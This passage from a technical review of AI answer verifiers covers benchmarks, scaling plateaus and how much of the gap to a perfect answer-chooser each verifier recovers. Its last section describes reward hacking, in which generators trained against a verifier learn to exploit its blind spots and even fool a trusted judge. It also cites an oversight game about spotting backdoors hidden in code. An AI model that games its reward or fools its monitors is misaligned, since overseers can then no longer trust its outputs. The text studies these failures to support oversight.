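| By a perfect chooser | about 72% | 100% |

The verifier that did better on matched negatives recovered twice as much of the gap. This result comes from only one generator and one set of videos, but it is direct evidence that a test with matched negatives can predict a verifier's usefulness better than an easier test.

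### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A verdict has only two values, so a verifier can easily be right by accident. Another way to make a benchmark harder is to ask the verifier for its reason and grade that too.

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 proofs that models had written for university-level problems. Mathematicians judged each proof and marked the first "fatal" error, one that invalidates the whole argument, separately from slips that are easy to repair. A verifier had to give a verdict and explain it. A second model then compared the explanation with the experts' analysis, and on this comparison it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

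Kong and colleagues summarise the true-positive and true-negative rates (TPR and TNR) with their harmonic mean, which they call balanced F1:

balanced F1 = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR).

It stays low if either rate is low. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, where balanced accuracy would give it 50%.

Grading the reasons lowered the average true-negative rate from 57.5% to 45.2% and balanced F1 by 9.0 points. So about a fifth of the correct rejections had an explanation that did not match the real problem. The table gives the rates for some of the 11 models.

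| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% |

The last two accepted over 95% of valid proofs but rejected fewer than two fifths of invalid ones, and fewer than a third for the right reason. Their high acceptance rate is weak evidence of their ability to check proofs, because a verifier that accepts everything also accepts every valid proof.

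The stricter verifiers made the opposite mistake. In Kong and colleagues' error analysis, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated a minor issue, such as a conventional omission, as a serious fault. The cause may be an unstated standard more than the mathematics, since how much detail a proof needs is partly a convention.

Kong and colleagues also compared checking with proving on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid proofs for the right reason, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models. The correlation between proof writing and balanced F1 was only 0.21, partly because some strong provers also rejected many valid proofs. The first correlation suggests that checking such proofs doesn't take much less ability than writing them, since otherwise the weaker provers would probably have caught errors about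 as well as the strong ones.

Specialised training can raise a verifier's score. Kong and colleagues trained the 35-billion-parameter Intern-S2 on expert labels and tested it on 94 proofs not used in training. Rewarding correct verdicts alone raised its balanced F1 from 61.5 to 66.4. Rewarding sound explanations as well raised it to 69.0, though with only 94 proofs this further 2.6-point gain could be noise. The score reached 82.1 with more training data and a rule that accepted a proof only if eight separate checks all approved it. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs. Most of Intern-S2's lead came from accepting more valid proofs (79.4% against 63.2%), so it may mainly have learned the experts' standard of rigour.

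Graded reasons can also distinguish verifiers whose verdicts are almost equally accurate. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures "spurious correctness", the share of a judge's correct verdicts that rest on an unsound reason. In the paper's example, someone describes a presentation that went badly, and a judge correctly picks the more sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason.

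On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored 88.5% and 87.9%, but 36.7% of RRM's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 20.1% of Qwen's. Counting only correct verdicts with sound reasons also widened the gap between small and large models. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model dropped from 85.3% to 61.9%, while GPT-5 with reasoning dropped from 92.6% to 89.4%, so the gap between them grew from about 7 points to more than 27.

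These figures are less certain than those for proofs. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and did the grading, so a judge that reasons like Gemini has an advantage. People can also have several good reasons for preferring one reply to another, while a proof's fatal error is easier to identify. A judge may also detect a real error but explain it badly.

Security bugs provide ready-made matched negatives, because a function is often nearly identical before and after a fix. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, gave four models 64 such pairs. Every bug involved a program using memory after releasing it. The models classified 46% to 60% of the functions correctly, about the same as guessing, and called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of pairs.

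About 60% of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with claims that were made up or impossible to verify from the code. In one example, a model correctly reported the bug but blamed a function that does not release the memory, because an outdated comment said it did. Hu and colleagues found flawed reasoning as often behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones. This is to be expected, because accuracy was so close to chance that many of the correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses.

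### Injected errors and natural ones

Inserting an error into a correct answer is the simplest way to make a matched negative. The person who inserts the error knows where it is, so the labels are easy to produce and reliable. But a verifier that catches inserted errors may still miss the errors models make on their own.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this with small models on multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They inserted wrong steps into worked solutions and trained the models to announce the mistake and correct it. They then gave each model solutions that stopped right after an error. Some errors were inserted, and others were natural errors made by a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions.

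| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

For multiplication, the inserted errors closely resembled natural ones. Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and had their program generate 10,000 errors at the same point in each solution. The program reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. The models had therefore trained on very similar mistakes but still missed many of them in natural solutions.

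A likely reason is that a model makes natural errors where it rates a wrong step as plausible, and a verifier built from the same model will probably rate that step as plausible too. The same verifier may rate an error inserted at a random point as implausible. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about models that check their own work, but weaker evidence about a verifier with different training, which may not accept the same wrong steps.

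Inserted errors can also be more subtle than any that a generator is likely to make, or leave traces that a simple classifier can detect, as in Who&When Pro. The safest design uses errors that models made naturally and matches the right and wrong answers for source and style. RM-Bench does this for maths and code, but its chat errors are inserted. The proofs in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* have natural errors and expert labels, but no matched correct versions.

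### Whether the harder negatives are too hard

Matched negatives may be harder than the wrong answers a verifier will meet in use. If so, a low score on them exaggerates how often it will fail. Suppose a share w_k of a generator's wrong answers is of type k, and the verifier rejects a share a_k of that type. Its true-negative rate in use is then

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

A verifier that rejects 95% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones has a true-negative rate of 90.5% if a tenth of the errors are subtle, and 59% if four fifths are. It would score 50% on a test made only of subtle errors.

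The objection is strong against some of these tests. Few generators will write "# good" after every line of a faulty program unless they are rewarded for it. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong answer always has the more attractive style, while answers from one generator tend to look alike. For this reason, Liu and colleagues used normal accuracy when they compared reward models' scores on code with the performance of generators trained with those models. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which repeated checks by Intern-S2 disagreed, so their scores describe difficult cases. This selection may have been especially unfavourable to Intern-S2.

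The objection fails for the natural videos, where the wrong answers that were easy to invent were rare. Only 3 of the 100 errors that Weng and Huang classified denied the event, while 73 changed a detail, as the content-matched negatives did. A general argument about difficulty can't replace this kind of count, which only requires someone to sort a sample of the generator's mistakes.

Subtle errors also matter more than their frequency suggests, because the verifier is more likely to accept them. In the example where a tenth of the errors are subtle, the verifier accepts 5% of the obvious errors and 50% of the subtle ones. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, it therefore accepts 45 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. More than half of the mistakes that reach the user are subtle, and a benchmark with only obvious errors would not test for them.

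## Comparisons across benchmarks and verifier sizes

Researchers can also get evidence from existing benchmarks by testing one verifier on several benchmarks, or verifiers of several sizes on one benchmark. Both comparisons are easy to misread. Two benchmarks usually differ in more than difficulty, so a gap between their scores may have another cause. Scores that stay level as verifiers grow can mean that every size succeeds, every size fails, or every size succeeds on the same part of the benchmark.

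### One verifier on two benchmarks

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a 72-billion-parameter process reward model, trained to score each step of a maths solution. It scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a verifier must identify the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave it the same task on new solutions, and it scored 37.3. Both figures are balanced F1, which here combines how often the verifier accepts a correct solution and how often it identifies the first wrong step in a flawed one.

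The new problems are harder, but other things changed too:

| | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the problems | Older public benchmarks, from school maths to olympiads | 80 olympiad-level problems made public since July 2024 |
| Share that are open-ended | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Models that wrote the solutions | Weak to medium | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 |

A verifier may have seen the older problems and their answers in training, and could then spot a wrong solution by its final answer. This helps much less with open-ended problems, such as proofs. Stronger generators may also make errors that are harder to notice. Pandit and colleagues also use a strict standard of correctness, counting a step as wrong if it lacks sufficient justification or builds on an earlier mistake.

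The model's training may not suit the new task either. According to Pandit and colleagues, process reward models learn whether a step could lead to the right final answer rather than whether the step is correct. A proof often has no such final answer.

Solution length could affect verifier scores even if every step were equally easy to check. A verifier that judged 95% of steps correctly, with independent errors, would accept a fully correct five-step solution 77% of the time and a fully correct ten-step solution 60% of the time. The solutions in Hard2Verify average 9.3 steps, but Pandit and colleagues don't compare this length with that of ProcessBench's solutions.

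The drop therefore shows that the ProcessBench score poorly predicted performance at checking frontier models' proofs, but it doesn't show why. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell even further, from 58.0 to 2.5, because it marked almost every solution as correct. It identified the first wrong step in only 2 of 158 faulty solutions. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing, but that is too high for this task, because a random guess would rarely pick the first wrong step out of nine.

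The 7-billion-parameter version of the same process reward model scored 32.5, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 37.3. This difference is too uncertain to show even a small benefit from the tenfold increase in size. The published rates correspond to 18 sound solutions and 82 faulty ones, and the larger model judged two more of each correctly.

### Level from 8 to 32 billion parameters, then rising

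Pandit and colleagues also asked ordinary language models to judge every step. For this task, balanced F1 combines the share of correct steps accepted with the share of wrong steps rejected.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 38% | 54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 37% | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% | 48% | 64 |
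| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% | 71 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86 |

The larger Qwen3 model and GPT-5 score above 53, so the benchmark doesn't impose a ceiling at about that score, though results from the first three models alone would suggest one. Nearly all the difference in scores comes from how often the verifiers reject wrong steps, since even the weakest accepts more than 90% of the correct ones.

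Wrong labels can't explain the plateau either. A solution counts as correct only if all its steps are. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 184 of 200 solutions, so unless it shares their mistakes, at most 8% of those labels are wrong. Some shared mistakes are possible, because the experts could consult language models. But Qwen3-32B agreed with the experts on only 115 solutions, far too few for label errors to be the main cause.

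Raising reasoning effort improved scores more than increasing model size. At low effort, gpt-oss-20B scored 59.7 and gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5, so a sixfold increase in size added less than 2 points. High effort raised the two scores by 11 and 13 points. Taking the majority of up to 16 low-effort verdicts from the smaller model barely helped. A study that varies model size while keeping reasoning effort low could therefore find a plateau that higher effort would remove.

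Pandit and colleagues also compared how often three models write correct steps with how often they judge their own steps correctly. The models usually scored higher at judging, which the paper takes as evidence that checking is easier than solving. The comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because a verifier that accepts every step is right whenever the step is correct, and so scores the same on both measures without checking anything. A verifier that catches even a few errors without rejecting many correct steps will score higher at judging.

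### Harder problems and stronger generators

A better comparison changes one factor at a time. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and verifier. The problems covered mathematics (2,347), exam knowledge (1,196) and reasoning about text (901), and all had known answers that the verifiers did not see.

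Each generator answered each problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by averaging the generators' success rates on it. They then gave every verifier eight answers from each generator, four right and four wrong where possible.

Problem difficulty mostly affected the true-positive rate. In all three domains, verifiers accepted correct answers more often on easier problems. The true-negative rate showed no consistent trend with difficulty, although it also rose as problems got easier for two models that reasoned at length before the verdict.

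The strength of the generator mostly affected the true-negative rate. In mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rejected 68% of wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of wrong answers by Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had given at least one wrong answer. A possible reason for the difference is that, in a sample of wrong answers, fewer of those from stronger generators contradicted themselves, contained arithmetic slips or lacked a final answer.

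Mislabelled problems could exaggerate this effect. If the official answer is wrong, a strong generator's answer may be right but marked wrong, and a good verifier will accept it. Keeping only problems on which the strongest generators sometimes failed makes such cases more common. But mislabelling can't account for most of the drop, because about three quarters of the labels would have to be wrong for it alone to lower the rejection rate from 68% to 17%.

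A benchmark's wrong answers therefore become outdated as generators improve. A verifier that rejects two thirds of the errors from an older, weaker generator may miss most of the errors from a newer one.

### Verifiers that solve the problem again

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's. On a hard problem, the verifier is more likely to get the answer wrong and therefore reject a correct candidate. This would explain why difficulty affects the true-positive rate.

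As a test of the explanation, GPT-4.1-mini reviewed GPT-4o's written checks. On hard problems, 39.1% of the checks that rejected a correct answer contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. This supports the explanation for a large minority of these errors but leaves the majority unexplained.

Some scores below chance also fit this account. Suppose a question has three options and a verifier's own answer is wrong. The verifier will reject every correct answer, because none matches its own. It will reject a wrong answer only if the generator picked the other wrong option, which happens half the time. Its true-positive rate is 0% and its true-negative rate 50%, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 50% on hard reasoning problems, where the questions had few options. They saw no such effect in mathematics, where two wrong answers seldom match.

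The same reasoning gives a benchmark for the verifiers themselves. Suppose a verifier ignores the candidate's solution, solves the problem with probability p, and accepts the candidate if the answers match. It accepts a share p of correct answers. It also rejects at least a share p of wrong ones, since its own answer is right that often. If m is the chance that a wrong candidate matches the verifier's own wrong answer, then

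balanced accuracy = [p + p + (1 − p)(1 − m)] / 2,

which always lies between p and (1 + p)/2.

On hard maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and had a balanced accuracy of about 70%, which is what it would get by solving the problems again if wrong answers never coincided. On problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% but had a balanced accuracy of only about 75%, slightly below the range expected from solving again. The figures are approximate, but they provide no evidence that these verifiers benefited from reading a solution instead of producing one. The medium-difficulty result suggests that plausible wrong solutions may have misled the verifier on problems it could have solved.

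According to the theory, a verifier can check some answers with much less work than solving takes. A model that checks by solving doesn't save this work, so its score depends on how well it solves. A low score from such a model may reflect its method more than the minimum work the check requires.

### Ties where neither verifier adds much

Across all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at verifying. On medium problems, verification improved steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard maths problems, it improved at first and then levelled off. For example, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both verified answers with a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

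On the easiest problems, a model's solving ability no longer predicted how well it checked answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the problems in one group, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points, so knowing the right answer was not enough to reject a persuasive wrong solution.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much a verifier improves accuracy by comparing the share of correct answers among those it accepted with the share in the full set. The gains from GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B were closest on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, and when the generator was strong. In all these cases, both verifiers raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points.

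Ties between small and large verifiers have different causes. On easy problems there is little to gain, because if 95% of answers are already correct, a perfect verifier adds only 5 points. Measuring gap recovered would show whether either verifier had captured that gain. On hard problems and with strong generators, much of the possible gain may remain, and neither verifier captures it. A small verifier can replace a large one in these cases without much loss, but only because the large one adds little accuracy.

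With GPT-4o filtering its answers, Gemma2-9B narrowed the gap with Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5 on a group of fairly easy maths problems, because the weaker generator's errors were easier to remove.

### A small verifier trained on the verdicts of 33 others

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) make a case for verification that takes little compute. Their system, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and LLM judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They then trained a 400-million-parameter verifier to imitate the combination.

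Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers, which it has to identify with very few labels. It does so by looking at how often they agree. Let π be the share of answers that are correct. Let aᵢ be verifier i's true-positive rate, and bᵢ the share of wrong answers it accepts. If two verifiers make independent errors, the chance that both accept an answer is

π · aᵢ · aⱼ + (1 − π) · bᵢ · bⱼ.

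Counting the left-hand quantity in each equation requires no labels. Many pairs of verifiers give enough equations to estimate all the error rates. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate π from labels on 1% of the questions. The method's weak point is its assumption that the verifiers' errors are independent. If several verifiers favour the same style, they will agree often, and the method will count their shared bias as accuracy.

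Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks, and each method picked one:

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 0% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 16% |
| Reward model with the highest RewardBench score | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Perfect chooser | 91.9% | 100% |

The reward model with the top RewardBench score barely beat a simple vote. Weaver did much better, so the verifiers together provided information that the top-ranked one did not. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explore fitting separate weights to groups of questions, sorted by the observed ratio of right to wrong answers. This could inflate the result, because a user without an answer key could not sort questions this way.

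The 400-million-parameter model learned to predict Weaver's scores from a question and an answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance. That figure overstates the result, because picking answers at random would keep about 60%: Weaver's accuracy was 72.1%, and the first answer was right 42.9% of the time. Still, the small model recovered nearly three quarters of the gap. The paper reports a 99.97% reduction in compute, but its totals for 100 answers, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs, work out to a reduction of about 97%.

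A model this small probably did not learn to check graduate-level physics and chemistry. It was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. If answers to the same question appeared in both sets, the model could have learned which option the 33 verifiers preferred for that question, then looked for that option in the test answers, without using any science.

If no question appeared in both the training and test sets, the model must have learned something that applies to new questions. It could be partly checking the reasoning, or it could be detecting a habit of Llama 3.3, such as writing longer or more hesitant solutions when it is wrong. Either would be useful for choosing among Llama's answers to similar questions, but another generator might not share the habit. Testing the model on new questions, on answers from a different generator, and on answers shown without the question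 would help show what it learned. The test set is also small. A fifth of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 40, so an accuracy near 71% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Weaver's results on model size don't settle the matter either. It reached 70.0% with verifiers of up to 8 billion parameters and 87.6% with verifiers of up to 72 billion. But the generator also grew from 8 to 70 billion, so the two sets of verifiers judged different answers.

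### Terminal tasks, where the larger verifier wins

Suvarna and colleagues did keep the answers fixed in their study of computer-terminal tasks, where GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, recovered much more of the gap than Qwen3.5-9B. They also tested Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for terminal work. Suvarna and colleagues then repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is harder than their first benchmark, TBLite, and with attempts by other models. The table gives the share of the gap that each verifier recovered:

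| Attempts judged | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | Lead of GLM-5.2 over Tmax-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B's on TBLite | 53% | 31% | 28% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B's on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65% | 45% | 41% | 20 points |
| Tmax-9B's on TBLite | 72% | 23% | 22% | 49 points |
| Tmax-9B's on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 52% | 44% | 41% | 8 points |
| GLM-5.2's on TBLite | 74% | 32% | 31% | 42 points |
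| GLM-5.2's on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 52% | 47% | 44% | 5 points |

The large verifier outscores Tmax-9B in every comparison, by 5 to 49 points. With Tmax-9B's attempts, the 49-point lead on TBLite corresponds to about 14 of the 100 tasks. The 8-point lead on Terminal-Bench corresponds to about 2 of 89 tasks, which could easily be chance, and a researcher who ran only that comparison might have reported a near-tie.

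In one task, only 1 of 32 attempts succeeded. Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of the 32 as successes, so its choice was no better than a random pick. GLM-5.2 found the attempt that worked. The records include the output of each command, so both verifiers could read much of the evidence.

These models differ in developer and training as well as size. The verifiers also read text records without running commands, and on TBLite the researchers cut records longer than 48,000 tokens. A small verifier that could run its own tests might do much better. Suvarna and colleagues propose trying this next, to separate the ability to verify from the ability to judge a long record by reading.

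### A curve that is flat near chance

Similar scores across verifier sizes can also mean that every size fails. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested verifiers on bibliography entries. Its main test set has 513 real entries and 606 false ones. Some of the false entries cite papers that don't exist, and others give a real paper the wrong authors or venue. Most of the verifiers were language models with no access to a database.

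| Verifier | Real citations accepted | False citations rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6% | 98% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5% | 98% | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 99% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 98% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47% | 86% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 91% | 88% |
| Script that only looks up the DOI | 96% | 22% | 59% |
| bibtex-updater, a program that searches databases | 95% | 82% | 88% |

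The four smallest models labeled nearly every citation false, and an eightfold increase in size made no difference. This is not apparent from their ordinary F1 scores for detecting false citations, which were all about 0.70, because a verifier that rejected every citation would score about the same.

Lack of information is probably one limit on verifier scores. Reasoning alone can't establish whether a plausible title belongs to a real paper, so a model without a database has to remember the paper, and larger models can remember more. A script that checks only whether a citation's DOI (its permanent identifier) exists had a higher balanced accuracy than the four small models. The program that searches several databases matched Claude Opus 4.7, although Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark and treat its score as an upper bound.

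GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real citations in the main test set, but 76% in a set of papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were probably not in its training data. The higher rate for recent papers is also what one would expect if the model's verdict depended on whether it recognised the paper.

But a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search databases, it rejected more false citations (97%, up from 84%) but also slightly more real ones (48%, up from 41%). It tended to call a citation false as soon as one database had no match, although every database has gaps. The wording of the prompt also changed the share of real citations that some models rejected by 10 to 37 percentage points. The small Qwen3 models may therefore have both too little information and a poor rule for what to do when they don't recognise a paper. Giving the same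 four models a lookup tool, with an instruction not to reject a citation just because one database has no record of it, would test both.

Simple shortcuts in the data seem unlikely to matter much. A classifier that saw only features such as title length, the year and the number of authors was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always answering "false".

### Training and size in formal geometry

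More training can matter as much as more parameters. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each geometry problem. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model as a verifier on 31,701 geometry solutions labelled by their final answers, and used its scores to weight a vote among the answers.

On 184 hard problems of a familiar kind, majority voting was right 42.9% of the time. Adding the small verifier trained on the subject raised this to 53.4%, a gain of 10.5 points. Replacing that verifier with a 32-billion-parameter one raised it to 57.6%, a further gain of 4.2 points, or about eight problems.

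This is only a rough guide to how much data and size help. The first gain is a trained verifier's improvement over no verifier, and the larger verifier also belongs to a newer model family. A clean comparison would test both sizes with and without the geometry training.

The trained verifier did less well on a second set of 441 problems, most of which an existing geometry solver had failed to solve. A single solution had the right answer for 24.2% of these problems, and at least one of the 16 solutions had it for 68.9%. Majority voting was right for 33.6%, which closed 21% of the gap between those two figures. The verifier-weighted vote was right for 38.0%, which closed 31%. Part of the gain from a verifier-weighted vote therefore comes from the voting itself.

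Yue and Qu also show that an average can hide a weak verifier. The verifier's AUROC on the second set was a seemingly good 0.82, but when only one of the 16 solutions was right, it ranked that solution first in 15% of cases, compared with 6% for a random ranking. A correct solution is chosen only if it scores higher than every wrong one, and one of those may be very convincing.

The labels are also a problem. GPT-5.4 reviewed 195 solutions with the right answer and found that the given facts supported only 12 of them. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. About 12% of all GPT-5.4's rejections, which include solutions with wrong answers, involved facts that the text did not settle, so some may be too harsh. The selected solutions also aren't a random sample. Even so, "has the right answer" and "is a valid solution" are clearly different labels here, and a verifier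 could do well on one and badly on the other.

### A curve with two flat parts

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose a simple model that allows for both kinds of plateau. They describe a model's skill at a particular task as a function of its general capability, g:

- below a threshold g₁, skill stays at a low level L;
- between g₁ and g₂, it rises in a straight line, as L + k(g − g₁);
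- above g₂, it stays at L + k(g₂ − g₁).

They measure skill with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. An overseer and the system it supervises each have a separate curve, and the gap between their ratings gives the chance that oversight succeeds.

They fitted such curves to several games between language models. For an overseer 400 points weaker in general capability, the curves gave a success rate of 51.7% in a debate game, but only 10.0% in a game where the overseer must find a backdoor hidden in code. These rates allow for a chain of intermediate overseers where that helps. If a 400-point gap in general capability produced a 400-point gap in the game, a single weaker overseer would succeed 9% of the time. The backdoor result is close to that figure, while in the debate game the stronger side's general lead gave it little advantage.

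Under this model, the small Qwen3 models in *HALLMARK* would be on the lower flat part, and a verifier that catches every error in an easy benchmark would be on the upper one. These two cases are easy to tell apart by their scores, provided the measure gives no credit for accepting or rejecting everything.

A mixture of easy and hard items is more difficult to recognise, because it can produce a plateau in the middle of the curve. Suppose 70% of a benchmark's items are easy, and verifiers with a billion parameters or more judge them with 98% accuracy. The other 30% are hard, and every verifier below 100 billion parameters guesses, with 50% accuracy. Verifiers between those sizes all score 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 83.6%. If a stronger verifier judges 90% of the hard items correctly, its score jumps to 95.6%. The plateau at 83.6% is an average of accuracy that has saturated on the easy items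 and accuracy that hasn't yet risen above chance on the hard ones. It doesn't come from shortcuts or wrong labels, and it isn't a limit set by the task or the benchmark.

### A scaling study that can separate the readings

To find out what a flat score curve means, a study should give every verifier the same candidate answers, taken from at least one weak and one strong generator. Zhou and colleagues found that changing only the generator could lower the share of errors caught from 68% to 17%. The study should also report the true-positive and true-negative rates for each generator, because their average could stay flat while the two rates move in opposite directions.

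The items should cover several levels of difficulty, with a separate curve for each level. A problem's difficulty can be measured by how often other models solve it. Those models shouldn't include the verifiers under test, since an item would then count as hard partly because those verifiers had failed on it.

The verifiers should include at least four sizes from one family, with the same training and prompt, plus one much stronger model. On Hard2Verify, the Qwen3 models scored about the same from 8 to 32 billion parameters, and only the results from stronger models showed that higher scores were possible. Each size should also run with both a short and a long reasoning limit, because a short limit can cause a model to fail at checking answers it could otherwise check.

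Sample size matters more than most of these studies allow for. If two verifiers give different verdicts on 15% of n items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.15/n). With 200 items, the standard error is 2.7 points, so a true difference of 2 points would usually go unnoticed. With 2,000 items, it falls to 0.9 points.

Experts should also mark a random sample of the answers again, without seeing the original labels. If they find 8 errors in 200, the error rate is about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 7%. A verifier that judged every answer correctly would then score between 93% and 99%. A plateau at 95% may therefore be as high as the labels allow, but label errors alone would not explain a plateau at 85%. The sample should be random because a set of suspicious items would overstate the error rate.

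With a partial-input model as a further baseline, and extra information such as a lookup tool for some runs, the curves could distinguish most of the causes:

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| All sizes reach the label limit at every difficulty, and partial input scores near chance | Checking these answers takes little capability |
| All sizes score alike, and partial input does nearly as well | Shortcuts, or errors visible in the part that remains |
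| Hard items stay near chance until the strongest verifier, then rise | The smaller verifiers lack the capability |
| Scores stay low at every size and rise with a lookup tool | Missing information |
| Scores stay level with short reasoning and rise with long reasoning | Poor elicitation |

The first result would still depend on which wrong answers were in the set. If they were all obvious, the result would show only that obvious errors take little compute to catch. The study should therefore include matched wrong answers at each level of difficulty.

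Zhou and colleagues come closest to this design, with fixed answers, graded difficulty and 15 verifiers. But their verifiers came from several families, and they did not estimate how many labels were wrong. That omission matters most for the hardest problems, because a wrong label can make a problem look hard by causing correct answers to be counted as failures.

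## Training a generator against the verifier

Training a generator against a verifier makes every accepted answer more likely. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts therefore become more common, even if they were once too rare to affect the verifier's score on a fixed test set.

Suppose that 20% of a generator's answers are correct, and that a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, except that it always accepts answers in a certain odd format. One answer in a thousand has this format, and all of them are wrong. On a fixed sample, this flaw lowers the verifier's accuracy only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Now suppose that each round of training multiplies every answer's share by its chance of acceptance, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. Correct answers start out 200 times as common as the odd ones, but this ratio falls by 5% each round. After about 103 rounds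 the two are equally common, and after another 103 the odd format makes up over 99% of all answers.

### Comparing the reward with a trusted grader

To detect when a generator is exploiting its verifier, which they call reward hacking, researchers score the same answers twice during training. The verifier's score serves as the reward, while a second score comes from a more reliable grader that doesn't influence training. If the reward rises while the second score stalls or falls, the generator is exploiting the verifier. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported in 2023 that the distance training has moved a generator from its starting point predicts the gap between a reward model's scores and the true reward, according to *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

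Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the second grader is necessary. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). The reward depends only on p. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the reward improves but the share of correct answers falls from 0.45 to 0.40. In general, correctness falls whenever

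p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

The proof compares two cases with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training produces the same answers, rewards and updates in both, so no monitor limited to this record can distinguish them. To do that, someone has to audit some of the accepted answers. Even a quick look can count as an audit, since a person who notices that an accepted answer is blank is using outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like.

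The trusted grader can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of generators trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The generators also learned to fool the trusted judge, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

### Errors that a generator can learn to trigger

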